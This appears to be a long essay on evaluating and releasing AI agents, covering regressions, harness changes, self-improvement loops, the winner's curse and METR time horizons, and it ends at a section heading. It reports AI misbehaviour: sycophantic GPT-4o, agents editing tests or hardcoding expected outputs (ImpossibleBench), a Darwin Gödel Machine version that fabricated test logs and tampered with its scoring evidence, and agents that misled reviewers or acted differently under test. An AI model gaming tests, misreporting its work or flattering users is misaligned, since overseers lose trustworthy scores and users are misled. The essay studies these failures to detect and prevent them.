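Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also keeps a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user is away for more than an hour, the cache expires and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug repeated the deletion on every later request, so only the latest piece of reasoning survived.

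The agent kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The change had passed reviews by people and by software, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test could easily miss the bug even if it included the idle hour. Suppose the harness calls the model three times after the user returns:

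1. The first request leaves out the old reasoning, as intended.
2. The second should include the one piece of reasoning written since the user returned. It does, because the bug spares the latest piece.
3. The third should include two new pieces but includes only one.

A test that stopped after the second request would pass. Now that the cause is known, a unit test can set the clock forward an hour, use scripted model replies and inspect the third request.

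Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic. One ran only on its internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version looked normal. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the code from all the relevant repositories, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. This is one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

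### A prompt that made replies too short

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its replies, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, so Anthropic released the prompt with the new model on April 16.

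Anthropic found the harm while investigating the earlier complaints. It removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the margin of error. Reliably detecting a three-point loss can take more than 1,000 tasks, so the original tests may have been too small as well as too narrow. The drop could also be partly chance, since a developer who runs 20 evaluations should expect about one to show a significant difference even if nothing has changed. Chance is less likely, though, because two models showed the same drop. Withdrawing the instruction was easy, so Anthropic had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

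The three changes affected different users at different times, which made them look like one general decline. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, the idle-hour bug was still active. A user who saw no improvement that week could have concluded that reasoning effort had never been the problem.

### What one developer's logs show

Some users looked for evidence in their own traces. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit of 6,852 session files to Stella Laurenzo. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as an executive at the chipmaker AMD. The GitHub user benvanik posted the original text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote it from one developer's logs covering January 30 to April 1.

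| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In this developer's sessions, the agent did far less research before editing, and the user had to stop it more often. The logs don't show why. benvanik argues that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning, but the agent went from reading 6.3 files per edit in the week of February 2 to 3.2 in the week of February 23, before any of Anthropic's three changes. The logs also end two weeks before the length limit was introduced and cover less than a week of the idle-hour bug.

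Other things changed at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the developer went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different work could need different amounts of reading. Also, judging by the percentages, the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the third.

The developer wrote a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", which suggest that the agent is giving up early. The page reports that the script caught 173 cases after March 8 and none before. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer had added each phrase after seeing the agent use it, which made the script better suited to finding problems in the later period.

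The audit suggests a way to monitor an agent without grading any code. A company could track how many files the agent reads per edit across all its users and look for a sudden shift after a release. To find the cause, it would still have to run the old and new versions on the same tasks.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what the harness contributes by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with one fixed model. Each release ran twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

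The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. The average number of tokens per task rose by about 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, although the paper's summary calls this "nearly double". It uses the same phrase for tool calls, which ranged from 6.9 to 14.3 per task. Token use rose partly because the initial instructions and tool descriptions grew by 8% and the agent took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, so each extra turn uses more tokens than the last.

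Version 0.1.5 came out a day after the previous release and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. This was probably because developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed all the project's automated checks.

Every other degradation that Ben Sghaier and colleagues document also reached users after every test had passed. Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none runs the agent on representative coding tasks or limits the tokens it uses. Such tests would probably take too much computing to run for every release. The project publishes about ten releases a week, including previews, and the study's 3,500 runs took several weeks of computing. A token limit on a few fixed tasks would be a practical start. It would need few runs, because a 52% increase in token use is much easier to detect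 than a small change in success rate.

### What 50 tasks can and can't show

When Ben Sghaier and colleagues repeated a task with the same release, the result changed 12.3% of the time. They conclude that the differences between releases come from the harness, not chance, but their figures don't support that for any single pair of releases. With two runs of 50 tasks each, random variation between trials gives the difference between two releases a standard error of about 3.5 points. A difference would have to be about 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

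The largest improvement the paper reports from one release to the next is 7 points, which is at the edge of significance. Among 34 such comparisons, one or two would reach that size by chance.

The finding about the long-term trend is stronger because it uses all 35 releases. By a rough calculation, the study would probably have detected a steady rise of 6 points over the whole period, but it could easily have missed a rise of 2 or 3 points. The result therefore rules out a large gain from the harness on these tasks with this model, though not a small one. The increase in tokens is too big and consistent to be chance.

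Some releases probably were better than others. If all 35 had been equally good, their scores would typically have spanned about 10 points, but they spanned 16. We can't reliably tell from the study which releases were better, and the paper reports individual releases inconsistently. For example, it gives the success rate of version 0.5.0 as 27% in one place and 32.5% in another.

The tasks also leave out much of what the developers were working on. Support for more languages doesn't help an agent fix bugs in Python projects, though it may matter a lot to users. Each run had a ten-minute limit, which may have penalised later releases for taking more turns.

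### When users preferred the worse version

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after both its tests and a live experiment had favoured the new version. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent, but agent developers rely on the same kinds of evidence.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system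 prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The experiment measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. All of these measures can improve when a model tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the update's training signals, so the experiment partly measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

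Each part of the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company suspects that the combination caused the problem. It has since committed to blocking a release on the basis of testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good. This will sometimes delay a good update because of a mistaken hunch. A developer can reduce these delays by testing the hunch, for instance by giving both versions 50 weak business plans and checking which one praises them more.

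### Looking for harm before release

Anthropic found the harmful length limit through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure its effect. It now plans to run a broad suite on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to keep testing the effect of each line. If a prompt has 50 lines and the developer uses 1,100 tasks to detect three-point effects, testing the full prompt and each version with one line removed takes about 56,000 trials per model. Two or three harmless lines will also appear to matter by chance.

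A developer who removes prompt lines one at a time can miss harm that several lines cause together. Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A prompt of fifty lines has 1,225 pairs, too many to test one by one, so a developer might remove whole groups of related lines and split up only the groups whose removal changes the results.

In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's replies. OpenAI described a similar method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. It has the new model rewrite the old model's replies in recent conversations, then searches the results for new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company's paper on the method, found that it predicted rates of misbehaviour after release much better than the baseline methods did,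 at least for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of 1.5.

Shadow runs use more realistic requests than most suites, but running a second version adds cost, and the runs require access to private conversations, which OpenAI notes outside evaluators usually can't get. A shadow agent also needs a safe copy of every system it can change. If a shadow copy of a booking agent used the real payment system, a customer owed one refund would get two. Shadow runs can also miss bugs that depend on timing. If a run sent a saved conversation's messages one after another, it would never trigger a bug that appears only after an idle hour.

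### Releasing a change in stages

In a gradual rollout, a company releases the new version to a small share of users, checks the results and then increases the share. A harmful version therefore reaches fewer people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a 1% release would have reached 5 million. The company also has to support two versions at once, and a smaller release produces fewer complaints to learn from.

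A soak period is the minimum time a version must run before the company releases it more widely. It helps catch faults that take time to appear, but only if somebody is measuring the right thing. The length limit had several weeks of internal testing, and waiting longer with the same tests would probably not have exposed the problem. Staff also need to use the version that customers will get, which is why Anthropic now wants more of its employees on the exact public build.

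Soak periods delay good changes as well as bad ones. A project with ten releases a week can't give each one a week of testing without having about ten versions in use at once. It can bundle the changes into one weekly release, but then it's harder to tell which one caused a regression.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is the fastest remedy when the company knows which change is at fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But users also lose the good parts of the update, and a rollback can't undo what an agent has already done. An airline can restore its old booking agent in minutes, but it still has to find and correct the wrong refunds.

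All of these stages depend on somebody noticing the harm. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples helped it find and fix the three faults. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who points out that people can see and correct a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, while in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later. A company whose agents mostly work unattended therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal regressions.

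### What a live experiment can miss

In a randomised live experiment, such as the airline's comparison of two booking agents, chance decides which users get the new version. Cursor makes a coding tool, and Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that such experiments catch regressions that the company's offline suite misses. For example, code can look correct to a grader but feel worse to the developer using it. Cursor also tested the value of a search tool by removing it in a live experiment, which meant that some users had to work without it. The tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Jain gives no figures for how often the offline and live results disagree.

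Commercial products now offer the same method to smaller companies. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes one that compares versions of an agent on live traffic. The method still needs enough users. Anthropic's guide to evaluations warns that an experiment can take days or weeks to reach significance, and that it reveals little about why a measure changed unless the developer can also read the traces.

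As in a test suite, an average can hide a serious fault in a small group. Suppose a bug affects only the 5% of sessions that have been idle for an hour, and raises their failure rate from 20% to 30%. The overall rate rises from 20% to 20.5%, and the company would need about 100,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it looked only at idle sessions, it would need about 290 with each version, which it could find among 5,800 sessions of all kinds. But it would first have to think of separating idle sessions. If it searched 100 groups instead, about five would show a significant difference by chance.

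The real numbers would be higher still, because one person's sessions form a cluster. The company should also keep each person on the same version for the whole experiment.

Experiments can also interfere with each other. The two experiments that hid Claude Code's idle-hour bug were unrelated to deleting old reasoning. If a company runs dozens of experiments at once, a new version may look safe only because another experiment is masking its fault, and the fault will appear when that experiment ends. Repeating the comparison on the exact version customers will receive reduces this risk.

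Jain says that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures instead of trying to raise any single one. This helps when one measure is misleading and the others are sound. It would not have been enough for GPT-4o, because ratings, preferences and usage could all rise when the model flattered users. At least one measure has to be able to fall when users are pleased with a bad result. Examples are an expert's review of a random sample of replies and, for a coding agent, the share of its code that developers still keep a month later.

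## Why can the score rise when the agent has not improved?

Developers can automate the search for a better agent. A coding agent proposes a change, runs a test suite, and keeps the change if the score rises. Otherwise it reverts the change and tries another. This loop can test hundreds of changes unsupervised, so only the score determines which ones are kept. But the score can rise without a real improvement if the agent gets lucky, if the change helps only with the tasks in the suite, or if the agent exploits the tests instead of doing the work.

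### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, popularised this kind of loop in March 2026 with a program called autoresearch. Its agent edits the 630 lines of Python that train a small language model. It then trains the model for up to five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the predictions improve, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it restores the earlier code.

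*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. This test is better evidence than the agent's own results because the agent hadn't selected the edits for their effect on the larger model. The 20 edits therefore helped as a group, though some may have contributed nothing.

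One of the edits in Karpathy's results almost certainly contributed nothing. According to a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure, the last improvement the agent kept was changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed sets the random choices made during training, so changing it only redraws those choices. Karpathy later noted that seed 137 didn't help in another run.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

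Autoresearch improves the training of a different model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
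2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench Verified the most promising versions attempt another 140.
5. The program adds every version that can still edit code to the archive, even if its score has fallen.

The last step differs from autoresearch, which discards every edit that fails to improve the score. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a weak version can have strong descendants.

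After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent gave itself a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file. It also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best result, which raises the cost of each task as well as the score.

The researchers also ran the program on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems that the program used to choose between versions, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The gain was therefore 24 points on the 50 problems, while the full set gave a better estimate of 16.5. Even that estimate is slightly high, because the full set includes the 50 problems. The 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified has no such check, since it comes from tasks that helped to select the winning version.

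### Agents that rewrite their own harness

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. Live-SWE-agent writes new tools for itself while working on a task.

In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model improves its own harness. It runs a set of tasks, groups the failures by pattern and proposes small edits to address each group. Regression tests then determine which edits are merged. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) gives the agent more freedom, letting it rewrite all of the harness's source code, including the system prompt and the tools. A fixed layer underneath calls the model, executes its commands and records each run.

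### Picking the best of 100 changes

Suppose a loop tries 100 changes to a coding agent, none of which has any effect. It compares each one with the original on 500 tasks, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.6 points. Some changes will look better by luck and others worse. If the errors are independent, the change that looks best will appear to be about 4 points better than the original on average, and the figure grows with the number of attempts:

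| Useless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points |

Even with a significance test at the usual 0.05 threshold, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 100 useless changes will look significantly better. A loop that keeps any version that beats the best score so far would keep about four of the 100, and a chart of its best score would rise each time.

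In practice some changes do help. Suppose the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and follow the familiar bell curve. Then the best estimate of a change's true effect is

true effect ≈ measured effect × 1² / (1² + 1.6²) = 0.28 × measured effect

The highest-scoring of 100 such changes will appear to be about 4.7 points better, but its true gain will average about 1.3 points. The improvement is real, but it looks more than three times as large as it is. This overestimate is known as the winner's curse.

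*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found the same pattern in real loops. The loops' own estimates of progress were too high, both in loops built on Qwen models and in GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that improve prompts automatically. The paper predicts a larger overestimate for agents whose results vary from run to run, because luck has a larger effect on noisier scores.

### Held-out tasks and how they wear out

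Held-out tasks are tasks that a developer sets aside and uses only to check a final choice. After the loop picks a winner, the developer runs the winner and the original on these tasks. A change that won only by luck has an expected gain of zero on them.

This check can take far fewer evaluations than testing the candidates. In one of the loops in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, testing candidates took 1,280 evaluations, and running the original and final versions on 64 held-out items took another 128. A check that small removes the bias, but its result is still noisy. If results differ between the two versions on 13% of items, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the check could easily miss a real gain of 5 points.

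Held-out tasks become a less reliable measure of improvement when a developer keeps using them to make choices. Suppose ten loops each produce a winner, none of them better than the original, and the developer releases the one with the best held-out score. If the standard error is again 1.6 points, that version will appear 2.5 points better on average, because the developer selected it for its score on those tasks. *Self-Harness* accepts or rejects each edit partly on held-out tasks, so those tasks can't also give an unbiased measure of how much the final harness improved.

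*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much a score can rise without any real ability. It simulates a competition with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, in which a participant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions are enough to raise the score to about 57%, but the combined answers still score 50% on new questions. A loop that keeps arbitrary changes to an agent because each one happened to raise the score on the same tasks can produce the same kind of increase without improving the agent.

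### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less. Their rule, called the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the best one so far by a set margin:

- If the new score is higher than the best reported score plus the margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. It becomes the best reported score.
- Otherwise, report the old best score again.

With a margin of 2 points, five versions of an agent might produce these results:

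| Version | Score on the held-out tasks | Score that the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.7% | 60% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 60% |
| 4 | 62.6% | 62% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 62% |

The developer can't tell that version 2 scored higher than version 3, so they can't build on a difference that may be due to luck. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a 2-point margin allows at most about 50 new scores, however many versions the developer submits.

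If a developer tests k versions on n tasks, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On 500 tasks, going from 100 versions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only 13%. The guarantee is still weak for a suite of this size, because with 100 versions the second expression is about 28 percentage points, far more than the differences a developer cares about.

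A second version of the rule is more practical because nobody has to choose the margin. It compares the new agent with the best one so far, task by task, and requires a gain of more than one standard error, or 1.6 points in the coding example. In the experiment with random guesses, this rule produced only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where it barely changed the rankings. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the rule does little harm when it isn't needed.

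The Ladder assumes that each version has one fixed score, but an agent's score varies from run to run, so a loop could resubmit the same version until it scored higher by chance. Several agents working in parallel also have more chances to get a high score by luck. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. Agents that share their findings should therefore share one Ladder.

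A stricter rule for accepting changes doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, stricter thresholds improved single decisions on fresh data, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but didn't improve complete runs that reused the same tasks. Using more tasks for selection helped in some experiments, at 16 times the cost. It made no detectable difference in GEPA, which could search ten times as much with the smaller set.

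### Changes that suit only the suite

A change can raise the score on every run and still be useless outside the test suite. For example, all the tasks in a coding suite might keep their settings in a file with the same name. An agent that learns to open that file first will score higher, including on held-out tasks from the same suite. The habit only wastes a step on a customer's project that doesn't use that file name.

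*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Automatically evolved harnesses scored much higher on both the tasks used for the search and the held-out tasks, but on average 89% of the gain came from overfitting. Some harnesses contained fixed procedures that matched the way the game builds its tasks, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model at all. These procedures can fail after even small changes to the tasks. A developer could check for them by rewording the tasks or renaming the objects and seeing whether the gain remains.

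The paper identifies another source of overfitting. When a strong model writes the harness for a weaker one, it can include what it already knows about the benchmark. The weaker model then scores higher because of that knowledge, which won't help it with unfamiliar tasks.

On some suites, the gain disappears even on ordinary held-out tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The method produced clear gains on the tasks it was optimising, but the final test scores for three models changed by only +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. Thirty-four tasks may be too few to detect a modest improvement, but three results so close to zero give little reason to expect one.

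*RRSI* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of automatic harness search. The search optimizes the score on one suite, nothing rewards changes that also work elsewhere, and reported gains often don't hold on a different suite.

Newer studies use stricter checks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) improves a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests it on the other 450, enough to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 5 points. But both sets of tasks come from the same Python projects, so a harness fitted to the habits of Django's developers could still do well. *TransHarness* (2026) avoids this problem by improving the harness on a separate collection of tasks, freezing it, and then running it on two public benchmarks.

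The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper includes tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues gave the original and improved agents a different model, or moved them to the other benchmark:

| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Improved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Improved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

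All four scores rose, so the program had found generally useful changes. The agent improved using Polyglot scored 30.7% on that benchmark, and the one improved using SWE-bench did almost as well. But the agent improved using Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Polyglot's problems mostly involve writing one file, so the agent probably learned little from them about finding its way around a large project.

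A change can be an improvement even if its gains don't transfer to other kinds of tasks. If an airline's booking agent gets better at that airline's requests and no others, the airline has what it wanted. The transfer test should use tasks like the ones the agent will face after release, which may cover only a narrow range.

### Automated researchers compared with people

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a loop like these to find better ways of training models. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to correct each kind in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared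 their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

The researchers gave each group of tests a different job:

| Tests | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for each misbehaviour | The score that the agents tried to raise |
| Tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions | Rejecting methods that damaged the model's general ability |
| One held-out benchmark for each misbehaviour | Checking the leading method, and choosing which method to test further |
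| Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour | The final test, which played no part in any choice |

The researchers designed the score to make it harder to succeed by fitting a single benchmark. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the new method closed the gap between the original result and a perfect one. A rise from 60% to 70%, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

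The leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. On Petri, the chosen methods did better in almost every comparison, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers let the agents optimise for only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise. A varied set of tests therefore seems to protect against fitting the quirks of any one test.

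For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human method in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

That doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The agents could repeatedly revise their methods after seeing the scores, but the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, compared with about four human ideas for each misbehaviour. If all the methods were equally good and their scores equally noisy, the best of 150 would on average beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Retraining both winners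 with new random seeds and scoring them on fresh tests would remove the advantage of having more attempts, but not the advantage of feedback.

The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts. The agent was optimising the Petri score directly, whereas the main study used Petri as an independent test, so this result is more likely to be an overestimate.

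### Agents that exploit the tests

Test gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. A coding agent might edit a failing test, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer.

On an ordinary task, it can be hard to tell such a shortcut from a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem by using tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is two (12 and 18), but the researchers changed the test to require three. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description over the tests, so any agent that passes must have broken its instructions.

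The researchers altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems. One variant has a single wrong expected answer, and the other has two tests that contradict each other. They removed SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests still passed with the original fix or with no fix. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong expected answer and 54% of those with a contradiction, but only 2.9% of the short problems with a wrong expected answer.

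More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent's working conditions also made a large difference:

| Change | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, on short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, on SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, on SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

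The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. They helped less on SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54%. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered success on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided that loss, but it stopped only some of the cheating.

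As with weak tests, a version that games the tests on more of the tasks it can't solve will score higher without doing more useful work. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would select it, and would go on selecting versions that game the tests more often.

A rate from *ImpossibleBench* doesn't show how much gaming inflates an ordinary score, because agents can solve most ordinary tasks honestly. The rate is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent. If it rises after a change, the developer should read more traces before trusting a higher score. An LLM judge can help, but Zhong and colleagues found that judges caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86% to 89% on short problems.

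Those models are more than a year old. In the more recent study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) from automated researchers. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents used training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The rate is far below GPT-5's 76%, but these agents had honest ways to succeed, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

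The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper describes two failures involving false evidence. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote what looked like a test log, with all six tests passing, and then announced that it had fixed the problem, though it had never run the tests. This happened when the conversation had grown very long, and the researchers regard it as a hallucination, not an attempt to cheat.

The second failure came when Zhang and colleagues asked the program to fix the first. They scored each new version from 0 to 2 on whether it still invented tool results. One version made real progress and scored 1.67. Another kept inventing results but got a perfect 2.0 by interfering with the evidence used for scoring. A loop that selected versions by score alone would have chosen the one that scored 2.0. They discovered the problem by reading the code.

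Some safeguards set the rules before the result is known. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes that loops with a single score have raised that score by changing random seeds or narrowing the set of test cases. Its own loop records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that the agents can't alter. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method before seeing the score, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The final version of an agent should also be run on tests that the loop could neither read nor edit.

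An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, it might follow rules more carefully than it would with real customers, which would make its safety score too high. A change that helps the agent recognise tests could then raise the score without making the agent safer in use. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased the models' awareness of being tested. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, and compare test traces with a sample of traces from live use. If a new version skips the identity check in 1% of test conversations but 5% of similar live ones, the developer should base the release decision on the live figure.

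## What happens when agents can do more than anyone can measure?

An evaluation suite can show that an agent has improved only if the agent still fails some of the tasks and somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. Both conditions are getting harder to meet. METR faces this problem because it tries to measure the longest tasks that agents can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

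An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the time-horizon test that METR used until May 2026. It had 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with an automatic scorer. Software engineers made timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of 4 and 9 hours give √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded.

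Agents then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the agent's ability, and β is how steeply its chances fall each time t doubles. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.7:

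| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can leave the agent unsupervised for 8 hours. The 99% figure is also much less certain than the others, because it depends on the curve keeping its shape far from the middle.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

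### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

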